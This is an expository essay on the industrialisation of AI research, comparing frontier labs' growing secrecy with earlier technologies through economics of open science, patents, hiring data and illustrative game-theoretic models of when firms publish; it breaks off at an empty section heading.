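# The industrialisation of AI research and the closing of corporate labs, compared with earlier technologies

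## Open science, industrial research and what a lab can disclose

The industrialisation of AI research is the move of the field's leading work from universities to a small number of companies between about 2012 and 2026. People now call the companies that train the most capable models frontier labs. At first these companies published much of what their researchers found, but later they began to hold more back. The directors of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) protested in *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) that the openness on which the field had grown was declining. Other technologies, from steam engines to the human genome, have also had periods of sharing and of secrecy, so they can be compared with AI.

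"Industrialisation" can mean that company employees, rather than academics, do the leading research. It can also mean that the work shifts from a professor with a few students to large, capital-heavy projects with specialised staff. In AI the two have mostly gone together, because the biggest projects need more computing power, data and engineers than a university department can pay for, but either can happen without the other. Yann LeCun, who joined the telephone company AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988, did corporate research on an academic scale, and described one of the resulting systems, tiny by later standards, in a 1998 paper. The language model BLOOM is the opposite case. As Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, an international community of more than 1,000 researchers built it in the open, divided into over 30 working groups. Both LeCun and the BLOOM group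 published their work, so neither kind of industrialisation makes research secret by itself.

### Credit for being first

Open science is research whose results and methods are published so that anyone can test them and build on them. At the end of the 1950s, the sociologist Robert K. Merton offered an explanation of why scientists give away the product of difficult and expensive work. According to *The reward system of science*, a later summary of Merton's work, scientists share four norms: they judge claims without regard to who makes them, treat findings as common property, keep private interest out of their judgement, and subject every claim to organised scepticism. Institutions then give recognition to scientists who follow these norms.

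Economists later explained why the arrangement lasts even among people who care about their own careers. *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (David, 2003) starts from the problem of how to pay researchers. A university can check that someone turns up at the laboratory and gives the lectures, but it learns little from that about the quality of the research, so it has to reward results. A mine owner will pay about as much for the second ton of coal as for the first, whereas a second paper reporting the same finding is worth far less than the first, although it has some value as a check. Credit therefore goes to whoever made the finding first, and researchers prove they were first by publishing. *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) is the standard reference for this argument that researchers serve their own interests by disclosing their findings.

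Researchers receive a fixed salary, usually tied to teaching, which protects them against the large chance that a line of work leads nowhere. They also earn reputation, promotion, grants and prizes, depending on what other researchers in their field think of their results. This influences which problems they choose, because work that helps colleagues' research wins more of their esteem.

Open science benefits people other than the discoverer. They can quickly confirm or reject a finding, fewer groups duplicate each other's work, and a result may reach someone with the skill or equipment to use it in ways its discoverer could not. Economists use the term "spillovers" for benefits that reach people who did not pay for the research. David notes that the race for priority also leads rivals to withhold raw data and researchers to put too little effort into documenting shared databases. Researchers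 who give away their findings cannot collect what those findings are worth to others, so they need outside funding, usually from a government or a foundation.

### Patents and trade secrets

A company funds an industrial research laboratory from what its products earn, or what it hopes they will earn. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, distinguish scientists, who aim to add to a stock of public knowledge, from technologists, who seek the private income that discoveries can bring. The same person can do both, even in the same week.

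To earn that income, the company has to stop rivals from using its findings without paying, which is harder than protecting a physical good such as coal. Any number of people can use an idea at once without depleting it, and a seller can hardly describe an idea to a buyer without revealing part of it. Even selling a product shows rivals that it can be made, and David observes that knowing a thing can be done is already a step towards finding out how.

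A patent is one of the two main forms of legal protection. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) defines it as an exclusive right to an invention, and in return the inventor must disclose technical information about the invention to the public. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after it is filed. Rivals can then read how the invention works, but they cannot make, use or sell it commercially without permission in the countries where the patent applies. The right usually lasts up to 20 years.

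Unlike a patent, a trade secret requires no registration or disclosure, and its protection has no time limit. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the subject lists three conditions: the information must have commercial value because it is secret, only a limited group may know it, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as signing confidentiality agreements with staff. Protection ends once the secret is public, and it covers only improper ways of obtaining the information. A competitor may lawfully buy the product and take it apart, or reach the same result through its own research, and may even patent what it finds. Even so, Pooley (2013), in *Trade Secrets*, written when he was a deputy director general of WIPO, called secrecy the most common form of protection that business uses. Many firms also patent an invention while keeping secret how best to manufacture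 it.

WIPO advises that secrecy suits a manufacturing process better than a product, and works best where others are unlikely to make the same discovery. AI fits the first criterion better than the second. A training method is a process, and customers who use a model on the company's servers have no copy to take apart. But many groups work on the same problems at the same time, so others may well discover the method independently. The value of a secret therefore depends on lead time, meaning how long the firm holds a result before rivals find or copy it.

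### What an AI lab can disclose

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them, called weights or parameters. Developers choose an architecture (the layout of the network), assemble data and write code that trains the model by adjusting the weights little by little to improve its outputs. The computing power this takes is called compute.

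Developers can publish or withhold each of these ingredients separately. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a complete release. The list is for developers who have decided to release a model. For companies that may release nothing, it also matters whether outsiders can use the model and whether they know it exists.

The least a lab can disclose is that a model exists. At the closed end of Solaiman's scale, only a select group inside the developer knows about a system, even after its training is complete. Once a lab announces a model, rivals know that the result is possible, and journalists and governments can ask about it.

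A sentence or two can convey an idea. If a lab reveals that a certain kind of training data improves a model's mathematics, outsiders know where to look, even though they don't learn the quantities or settings. Learning that an approach failed is also useful, since it saves others the work of trying it.

A paper gives the method and the evidence together, so that readers can criticise the reasoning and, if there is enough detail, repeat the experiment. White and colleagues distinguish a research paper from a technical report, which should give enough detail for readers to understand a model's performance and uses but may not give enough to reproduce it.

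Evaluation results are a model's scores on tests, many of them standard ones known as benchmarks. They let outsiders compare models and see some of their weaknesses. But without the test questions and the code that ran them, readers mostly have to take the developer's word for the results. Even spacing, punctuation and capital letters in the prompts can have an important effect on a language model's performance, as Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*.

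If another team knows a model's architecture and size, it can build an untrained network of the same kind and roughly estimate what the model costs to run.

Access to training data lets researchers study what went into a model. Basdevant and colleagues give the example of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers train on, in which researchers have documented hate speech and low-quality text. The data is also needed to reproduce a model exactly, but companies seldom release it.

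Training code and its settings show how the developer turned data into a model. Others can use them to train on different data, or change one choice at a time to see its effect. Anyone who has both the code and the data, and can afford the compute, can in principle repeat the whole process.

The weights are the finished result of training, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model. They can then run the model on their own machines, study its internal workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so downloading one saves the recipient a large expense. But the recipient does not learn from the weights how to make the next model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes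 that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the rest of the training pipeline. It also stresses that releasing the weights is irreversible. Users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor what they do nor take the weights back.

With API (application programming interface) access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and other people's software sends it requests and receives its answers. Outsiders can test the model and build products on it, and some APIs also let them fine-tune it. The developer can monitor these users, limit their use or cut them off. An API can still reveal details the developer has not disclosed. Solaiman describes how testing software from EleutherAI, a research collective, allowed people to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its API.

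A lab can publish details of how it built a model without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-3. In 2020 the company published a long paper giving the architecture, the size of the largest version (175 billion weights) and the scores on dozens of tests. It then offered access through an API, which at first allowed only queries, but did not let the public download the weights. Researchers could therefore put questions to GPT-3 but could not inspect its weights to study what it had learned.

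People can disagree about whether a model is open even when all its components are released, because the licence may restrict how they are used. Solaiman classes BLOOM as fully open, but White and colleagues do not call it open because its licence forbids certain uses.

### AI research before 2012

Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* credits academic researchers with inventing nearly all of AI's core technologies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose career was typical of this academic setting, kept working on neural networks through long periods when most of the field had given up on them. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, he passed through two universities and a branch of Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council before becoming a professor at Carnegie Mellon in 1982 and moving to Toronto in 1987. In 1986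 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight in a network with many layers. A few corporate laboratories also contributed. Yann LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto before joining Bell Labs, and work there led to a handwriting reader that at one point processed more than 10 percent of the cheques deposited in the United States.

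Researchers compared their methods on shared datasets, such as TIMIT for speech and MNIST for handwritten digits, and reported the results at conferences. The most consequential of these datasets, ImageNet, began at Princeton in 2007. Fei-Fei Li, a new assistant professor, had an office next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, as Schwarz (2025) relates in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*. Li took the categories for her pictures from WordNet, a database of English words, and hired online workers to check the labels. ImageNet grew to 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories and strained the laboratory's budget for two years. It got only a poster session at a 2009 conference, so Li turned part of it into an open competition, which drew 11 teams in 2010. In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered AlexNet, a neural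 network trained on a pair of graphics cards made for video games. Its top five guesses included the right label for 85 percent of the images, 10 percentage points better than the previous winner. That October, Krizhevsky explained it to a packed room of computer vision researchers in Florence.

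## How AI research moved from universities into companies

The main ideas in AlexNet, including backpropagation, dated from the 1980s. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton added some technical improvements, but the biggest change was scale. They had more than a million labelled photographs and graphics cards fast enough to train a network on them in under a week. This suggested that a laboratory with more pictures and more chips would get a better network, and the large internet companies could afford more of both than any university.

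Hinton and his two students formed DNNresearch, a company with no other employees and no products, and Google bought it in March 2013. That December Facebook hired LeCun, by then a professor at New York University, to set up a laboratory later known as FAIR (Facebook AI Research). In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up that was training neural networks to play video games. Hinton and LeCun both kept university posts, so at first the companies shared them with Toronto and New York University.

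In December 2015 a group that included Sutskever, who left Google to join it, founded OpenAI as a non-profit so that it would not need to make a financial return. In early 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn returns up to a limit, because it wanted to spend much more on computing power and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, and Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone.

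### Costs beyond a university's budget

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, which presents data gathered by researchers at MIT, names three things that modern AI research needs: data, skilled people and computing power. The gap between companies and universities is easiest to see in computing power. In 2021 the models that companies built to recognise ImageNet pictures were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Size is only a rough guide, since a big network trained briefly can need less computing power than a small one trained for weeks. But academics were also short of chips. At Canada's national computing service for researchers, demand for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training, grew 25-fold after 2013. In recent years the service could meet only 20 percent of that demand.

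Public funding was small by comparison. US federal agencies spent about $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on DeepMind two years earlier, and the European Union planned to spend about $1.2 billion. In drug research, however, companies have paid for about half of the research in recent decades and governments and non-profits for the other half, so scientists outside the industry can draw on about as much money as the industry spends.

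The gap has widened since then. In 2023, an American task force proposed a national research computing service for academics, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) puts the 2025 AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook) at $380 billion, with $650 billion expected for 2026. Much of this money pays for data centres that serve customers as well as researchers, so the total isn't a research budget. Still, one percent of the 2025 figure would be almost nine times the task force's proposed annual spending.

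The companies' advantage in data is less certain. Brookings gives the example of WhatsApp, whose users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, but WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. Search queries, clicks and uploaded videos would be better examples. Developers of language models have also relied heavily on public web pages, such as those in Common Crawl. Universities can download these too, although they can't so easily pay for the chips to train on them.

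Careful work on data can partly make up for having fewer chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It gets results comparable to those of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer weights. Two Swiss federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model with open weights, data and development process. According to Schneier on Security, its developers wanted a trustworthy model for industry and public administration that respected data licences and covered local languages, rather than one that would compete with the frontier labs.

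### Where the researchers went

In 2004, 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70 percent did. Brookings compares this with the life sciences, where companies recruited 30 to 40 percent of new PhDs over the same period. The AI figures come from the Computing Research Association's Taulbee survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. On average, 73 percent of US institutions respond to the survey, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

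These percentages represent small numbers of people, and the universities' share seems to have fallen mainly because their hiring did not grow. In 2010, 76 new AI PhDs went into industry and 72 into academic jobs. In 2022, 280 went into industry and 79 into academic jobs. Academic hiring dipped to 42 in 2015, but over the whole period companies absorbed nearly all of the increase.

This has changed since 2022. According to Stanford HAI's data, the number of new AI PhDs rose by 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, while the share going to industry fell from 77 to 65 percent. Industry's hiring stayed nearly flat, at 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went to academia, eight to industry and six to government. Stanford HAI itself reports, not quite accurately, that industry's share stayed flat and that all of the growth went to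 academia.

That is a real shift, but it rests on data from two years and a few dozen people. Some of the academic jobs are also temporary postdoctoral posts, whose holders may later move to companies. Computing as a whole shows no sign of the same shift. At the 63 academic units that reported complete figures to CRA every year, 60.4 percent of new PhDs with known jobs went into industry in 2020 and 61.4 percent in 2025.

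Companies also hired established academics. Brookings reports that the number of AI professors leaving US computer science departments for industry has risen eightfold since 2006, much faster than the total number of computer science professors. But the data show only growth relative to 2006, not how many professors left. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that 90 percent of responding units lost at least one faculty member in 2025, but this doesn't show how many went to industry, because professors also retire and move to other universities.

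Which academics leave may matter more than how many. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), whose work is described on Schneier on Security, built a model from data on nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extremes, and the ratio could be high because very few of the veterans moved. Still, it suggests that companies were hiring people who might otherwise have led university groups for decades.

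### Leading models and leading results

With more chips and more researchers, companies came to dominate the field's results too. Brookings gives three measures of this. Industry's share of the ten largest AI models each year, ranked by number of weights, rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021, using three-year averages to smooth out jumps. Across 20 benchmarks for tasks such as translation, image recognition and robotics, industry had the leading model 26 percent of the time in 2013 and 90 percent in 2022. The share of papers at ten leading AI conferences with at least one author from a company rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020.

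Both the benchmark and the conference figures count joint work with universities as industry's, so industry's share includes work by some professors and students. The first two measures also favour size and computing power, which money can buy directly. Companies gained much less on papers, which may need only a good idea and a modest experiment.

In many sciences, universities do the basic research and companies turn it into products. Brookings argues that AI is unlikely to settle into this pattern, because the same piece of work is often both basic research and product development. The standard example is the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017 as basic research, and companies were using it in their own models almost at once. A company that leads in products can therefore influence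 which basic questions the field pursues. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), whom Brookings cites, provide some evidence of this. They found that researchers in companies tend to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and do less work on ethics and on uses such as health care.

### One notable model and two-thirds of the papers

In more recent data, the split between models and papers looks extreme. Stanford HAI counted 95 "notable" models for 2025, using a list kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Companies alone produced 87 of them and universities alone produced one. Five were joint projects and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI had the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Yet universities wrote 68.1 percent of the AI publications of 2024 for which the authors' institutions were known,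 and companies wrote 11.5 percent.

Both figures can be true because they count different things. Each of the about 258,000 AI publications in 2024 counts once, whether it reports a week's work on a single graphics card or a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The count of notable models includes only those that stand out from thousands of others.

The criteria for notable models in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* favour companies. A model needs to meet only one of them: more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance on a recognised task, comparable historical importance, or a high training cost. Epoch's staff may also add models at their discretion. Few university projects have a million monthly users. The cost threshold is $1 million or one percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. When leading developers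 spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, the threshold rises to several million, which makes it harder for others to qualify by cost. Citations are a fairer test for academics but take years to accumulate. Epoch keeps adding older models, so academia's count for 2025 may still rise.

Much of what universities do cannot appear on the list, because every entry has to be a trained model. A dataset such as ImageNet, a theorem, a new benchmark or a way of finding faults in somebody else's model would not count. Epoch gives the example of a paper that used small models playing board games to study how performance grows with scale, and that met none of the criteria.

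The list also misses models that companies train and never announce, because Epoch needs reliable documentation that a model exists. Its coverage is most thorough for language and vision, and probably worse in specialised areas such as audio generation. The figure of 87 to one is good evidence about who trains the most prominent models, but much weaker evidence about who has the ideas. Academics still write most of the field's most-cited papers.

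### Joint papers

Academics can get access to a company's chips and data by working with it. To measure how common such collaboration is, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 papers posted between 2021 and 2025 in the AI category of arXiv, a public site for papers that have not yet been through a journal. They used a language model to sort the papers by where the authors worked, and its labels were right for 93 of the 100 papers they checked by hand. The model left more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified. So for each year, they read a sample of 50 unclassified papers and assigned the rest to categories in the same proportions.

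On these adjusted figures, academics alone wrote about 64 percent of the 2025 papers, companies alone about 9 percent, and mixed teams about 28 percent. Companies therefore contributed to more than a third of the papers, mostly through mixed teams. This is close to their 38 percent share at the leading conferences in 2020, although the two samples are quite different.

Maganur and Kejriwal then asked how many mixed papers there would be if authors teamed up at random. Suppose a share *a* of all authors are academics and a share *c* work for companies. The chance that a paper with *k* authors has at least one of each is

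1 − (1 − *a*)^*k* − (1 − *c*)^*k* + (1 − *a* − *c*)^*k*.

If 80 percent of authors were academics, 20 percent worked for companies, and they teamed up at random, about 67 percent of five-author papers would be mixed. Bigger teams are more likely to be mixed by chance, and the formula allows for this. Dividing the actual share of mixed papers by the expected share gives an index that would be 1 if authors teamed up at random. In most months the index was between 0.23 and 0.37, or between about 0.33 and 0.47 once the unplaced papers were shared out.

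A low value is expected, because people mostly write papers with colleagues in the same building. The index would probably be below 1 for two universities as well. It is more interesting that the index showed no sustained rise over five years, even though the number of papers more than tripled and teams grew. Maganur and Kejriwal suspect that the gap in computing power keeps the two sides apart. That is plausible, but confidentiality rules or habit would produce the same numbers.

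### Research organised as production

AI papers also have more authors than they used to. The average paper in Maganur and Kejriwal's collection had 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025. The average rose from 3.8 to 4.8 for papers by academics alone, and from 4.6 to 7.7 for papers by companies alone. Author counts now vary much more among company papers. The published error margins imply that their standard deviation rose from about 3 authors to about 24. A typical company paper probably still has a handful of authors, but a few now have very long author lists.

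Author lists have also grown on papers about well-known models. The AlexNet paper had three authors, the Transformer paper eight and the GPT-3 paper 31. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credited well over 200 people, grouped by job. The groups covered pretraining (the first and most expensive stage, in which a language model learns to predict text), vision, adjusting the model's behaviour afterwards, evaluation and deployment. Within pretraining, some people looked after the data, some checked that the hardware was computing correctly, and others monitored training runs, which the report listed as "training run babysitting".

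That last job exists because so much depends on a single run. A lab cannot let every researcher train a full-size model, so researchers usually test their ideas on small ones, and the lab combines the best ideas in one large run. Stanford HAI reports that leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for more than 100 days. An unnoticed fault can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips. Working this way is more like working at a particle accelerator than in a professor's laboratory, because many specialists share one very expensive machine and none of them could repeat the result alone.

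Companies still bid for individual researchers, even when large teams do the work. Meta reportedly offered one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up training AI agents to use computers, $250 million over four years. Schneier on Security calls such spending misguided because studies of scientific publishing find that larger teams produce the work with the most impact, but those studies don't show that the members of a team are interchangeable. Much of the know-how in deep learning is still unwritten, Brookings notes, and exists only in the heads of the people who have done it, so a company that wants it has to hire them.

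## Why a company publishes its research and why it stops

When Google and Facebook began hiring deep learning researchers, they mostly wanted academics who had built their reputations by publishing. A company that forbade publication would have had to offer them something else instead, most obviously more money.

### What publishing brings in

Job offers to biologists show this trade between pay and the freedom to do science. A biologist finishing a postdoctoral post often receives several offers at once, so researchers can compare what different employers would pay the same person. Jobs that left more room for science paid less, even outside universities. Comparing offers made to different people hides the pattern, probably because the best scientists get offers that are better in every way.

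Some scientists care much less about publishing than others. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists. The extra pay they wanted for a company job that didn't allow publishing varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for nothing. Those who valued papers mainly as a way to get their next job asked for less than those who wanted to add to scientific knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more, so a company that wants the best has to pay a larger premium. Companies that make offers as large as Meta's can probably afford it.

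A company also does research partly to understand other people's. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm's own research builds its absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise and use outside discoveries. This is a reason to do research rather than to publish it, but researchers who go to conferences and exchange drafts hear about new work early, and colleagues are likely to tell them more if they can share something in return.

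Papers can also impress investors, customers and regulators. A laboratory without a product has little else to show them.

Outsiders also criticise published work for free. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a solution, written by one of its models, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Within a month, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The team could find the mismatch only because OpenAI had released both documents. In October, OpenAI announced a result on another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills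 theory in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists studied it, so nobody else can look for mistakes until the committee releases it.

Finally, a company may profit when other firms adopt its methods. Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Free AI methods complement computer chips, because people who use the methods want chips to run them on. A chipmaker can therefore give its methods away and recover the cost of the research through chip sales. A company that sells access to an AI model has less reason to do this, because its methods are much of what makes its product better than a rival's.

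### What rivals gain

The main drawback of publishing is that competitors can use the results. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) tried to measure how much this harmed 3,807 publicly listed American manufacturers. They collected about 800,000 scientific papers and 1.3 million patents from 1980 to 2015, and took a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the inventors had used the research. They counted citations from a firm's own patents as internal use and citations from other firms' patents as spillovers to rivals, giving more weight to firms that sold similar products.

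Citations are a rough measure, because inventors can use a paper without citing it or cite one they never used. Arora and colleagues checked the citations against a 1994 survey of industrial lab directors. The firms whose patents cited other companies' papers were also the ones whose lab directors said other firms' research had helped them.

Firms published more when they used their own science and less when rivals used it. Doubling the citations to a firm's papers from its own patents was associated with roughly 5 percent more papers, and doubling those from rivals' patents with roughly 5 percent fewer. The second figure may be too low, because a promising field attracts both more papers from the firm and more patents from its rivals, which hides some of the drop in publishing. Arora and colleagues therefore re-estimated the drop using only the changes in rivals' patenting that research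 tax credits would predict, and it came to about 10 percent. They do not claim that these relationships are causal.

Investors seem to have valued a firm's research more if the firm used it and less if rivals did. One extra citation from a rival offset the value of about 0.63 citations from the firm's own patents, so research that both sides used equally was still worth doing. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center is the usual example of a laboratory whose discoveries benefited others, including Apple and Microsoft, but it also gave Xerox the laser printer, which earned back the company's investment.

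Rivals' use of corporate research grew faster than firms' use of their own. Between the mid-1980s and 2015, the tendency of firms' patents to cite their own papers rose by about 150 percent, and their tendency to cite rivals' papers rose by about 350 percent. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021) reports that citations by rivals and by the firm itself were equally common in 1990, but that rivals' citations were twice as likely by 2015. Meanwhile, the firms' papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60 percent, and their patents per dollar showed no clear trend.

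On the figures from Arora and colleagues, spillovers to rivals explain part of the fall in publications, and other causes explain most of it. They suggest that changes in citation could account for up to 40 percent of the fall, which looks too high. They multiply each percentage change by the estimated effect of a 1 percent change, which works for small changes but not for a rise of 350 percent. Their regressions use logarithms, and on that scale the same changes would have reduced publications by only about 13 percent. In the published version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) conclude that firms are likely to reduce the share of research in their R&D as they become more sensitive to rivals using their science.

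Rivals may also have become faster at building on a company's discoveries. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher quoted by Arora and colleagues, compares xerography with high-temperature superconductivity. Xerography, the process behind the photocopier, dates from 1937, and Xerox began to sell it in 1950. So few others took an interest that Xerox could patent a range of related techniques. When IBM scientists in Zurich announced high-temperature superconductivity in the 1980s, groups at several other institutions made important further discoveries within weeks.

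These data cover manufacturers and end before the AI boom. They also don't fully distinguish firms that do less research from firms that do as much but keep it secret. Across the United States, basic and applied research fell from over 31 percent of companies' R&D spending in 1985 to about 20 percent in 2008, so some firms really were doing less. The leading AI companies have faced the same threat from rivals while spending far more on research than before. They use the results in their own products so quickly that cutting research would badly hurt their business, so their remaining option is to disclose less.

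### Why patents help less in AI

Publications fell least in the life sciences, where patents are strongest. A drug company that has patented a molecule can publish its research and still stop others from selling the drug. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern) models disclosure as a bargain between a firm and its researchers. The two sides can agree to keep a discovery secret, patent it, publish it, or both patent and publish it. Patents and papers can support each other, so stronger patent rights may lead firms to publish more.

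Most industries rely less on patents than drug companies do. In 2000, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh reported the results of a 1994 survey answered by 1,478 industrial laboratories in the United States. In most manufacturing industries, the laboratories put more weight on secrecy and lead time than on patents.

Training methods for AI are even harder to protect with patents. A drug company that suspects a rival of copying its patented drug can buy a packet and analyse it. The evidence that a rival has copied a training method is in the rival's data centre, and the finished model's answers seldom reveal how it was trained. The patent holder may never learn of the infringement, let alone prove it in court.

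Even with proof, the patent might not help much. There are often many ways to get a similar improvement in training, so a competitor can change the method enough to avoid the claims. Courts may also reject claims that amount to a mathematical procedure. Since patent applications become public, a company that filed one would disclose its method to everyone, including firms in countries where it has no patent.

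### An illustrative model of when to publish

A simple model shows how these gains and costs can lead a firm to publish, delay or stay silent. The figures in it are hypothetical. Suppose a firm has a result that its rivals will find for themselves after *T* months. Until then, being the only one to have it is worth *m* a month. Publishing brings a benefit *B* in recruits, reputation and so on, but the benefit shrinks at a rate *δ* each month as the result gets old. Checking the paper for secrets and errors costs *c*. If the firm publishes after *d* months, its gain compared with never publishing is

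*B* · exp(−*δd*) − *m* · max(0, *T* − *d*) − *c*.

The middle term is the value of the lead the firm gives up by publishing before its rivals reach the same result. It is zero from month *T* onwards, because the firm has no lead left to lose. Let *B* be $40 million, *δ* be 0.05 and *c* be $6 million.

| Value of the lead per month (*m*) | Months until rivals find the result (*T*) | Gain from publishing at once | Gain from waiting until month *T* | Best choice |
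|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6 | $28 million | $23.6 million | Publish at once |
| $10 million | 6 | −$26 million | $23.6 million | Wait six months |
| $10 million | 40 | −$366 million | −$0.6 million | Never publish |

If the lead is worth little, the firm publishes at once, because waiting only makes the paper less interesting. If the lead is worth $10 million a month, the firm does better to wait out the six months, a delay Google DeepMind reportedly adopted for some of its papers. If rivals need 40 months to catch up, the firm keeps its valuable lead throughout, and by then the paper is too old for its benefit to cover the cost of checking it.

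Waiting out a six-month lead costs the firm $10.4 million of the benefit, so it waits only if *m* is more than about $1.7 million a month. Publishing partway through is never best, because each further month of waiting saves the same *m* but loses slightly less of the benefit than the month before. A firm that gains by waiting one month therefore gains even more by waiting the next.

Under this model, a company's publication policy can change because a lead over rivals becomes worth more money, even if its leaders' views on science stay the same. OpenAI had nothing to sell when it began as a non-profit in 2015, so a lead had little financial value to it. Once a company sells access to its AI models, a method that makes them better or cheaper to run can earn money every month. A company may keep some details secret even when this gives it only a short lead. If publishing a list of training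 settings would bring only $8 million in benefit, the firm in the example would never publish it, even though rivals would work it out within six months.

In practice a firm doesn't know *T*, so by waiting it risks losing the credit for being first. If coming second halves the benefit, waiting six months yields $8.8 million instead of $23.6 million, and the firm should publish at once unless its lead is worth more than about $4.2 million a month. As in the scientists' race for priority, this risk pushes companies towards openness as long as they care about credit.

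The model also treats publication as all or nothing, whereas a firm can describe an idea and leave out the settings that make it work. It leaves out rivals' responses and fears that others will misuse a result. It treats each paper as a separate decision, but researchers choose an employer by its general policy, so they may leave a company that withholds ten papers in a row, even if withholding each one made sense by itself.

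### Two labs that would both prefer openness

Rivals' responses matter because every lab also reads the others' papers. In another hypothetical example, two labs each have a result worth $5 million to the other. Publishing it costs a lab $3 million, net of the gains in recruits and reputation. The table gives the payoff to lab A and then to lab B, in millions of dollars.

| | B publishes | B withholds |
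|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B publishes, A gets $5 million by withholding and $2 million by publishing. If B withholds, A gets nothing by withholding and loses $3 million by publishing. A does better by withholding in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with nothing, although each would have had $2 million if both had published.

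There is some evidence that companies face payoffs like these. Arora and colleagues found that a firm's market value was higher when its rivals published more, and lower when rivals used the firm's own papers. But the dilemma arises only if a lab loses more than it gains by publishing. If recruits and reputation are worth more than the lost lead, each lab will publish regardless of what the other does. That may have been the case in the years after 2012, when companies were competing for a few well-known academics and had few AI products to protect.

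Labs that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes escape the dilemma. Suppose they produce new results every year, and each lab publishes as long as the other does but stops for good if the other withholds. A lab that keeps publishing gets 2 every year, while one that withholds gets 5 this year and 0 afterwards. If a lab values each year's payoff at a fraction *r* of the previous year's, publishing is worth 2/(1 − *r*) in total, which is at least 5 when *r* is 0.6 or more. Labs that expect to compete for a long time can therefore both keep publishing without a formal agreement.

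That arrangement is fragile in AI. A lab can't see what its rival keeps back. If a lab withholds its results and its rival takes two years to notice, the lab collects 5 twice, and *r* has to be at least about 0.77 for the arrangement to hold. A larger gain from withholding also raises the required *r*. If withholding one result were worth 20 instead of 5, *r* would have to be at least 0.9. A lab that believes the next breakthrough may decide the whole race has little reason to care what its rivals will share afterwards.

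*Disclosure or secrecy?* (Mukherjee and Stern, 2009) looks at a different kind of repetition, in which one generation of researchers follows another. The private return from keeping a discovery secret is the same whatever later researchers do, but the return from disclosing it depends partly on whether they use it. Openness can therefore sustain itself when researchers expect others to build on their work, but it can also unravel when they expect few readers and so gain little from publishing. In the publishing model, this means *B* depends on how many other people are still publishing. When several leading labs stop, a paper from one of the remaining labs may attract more attention for a while, but fewer people at the frontier will publicly extend the work.

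### Research directions in mathematics

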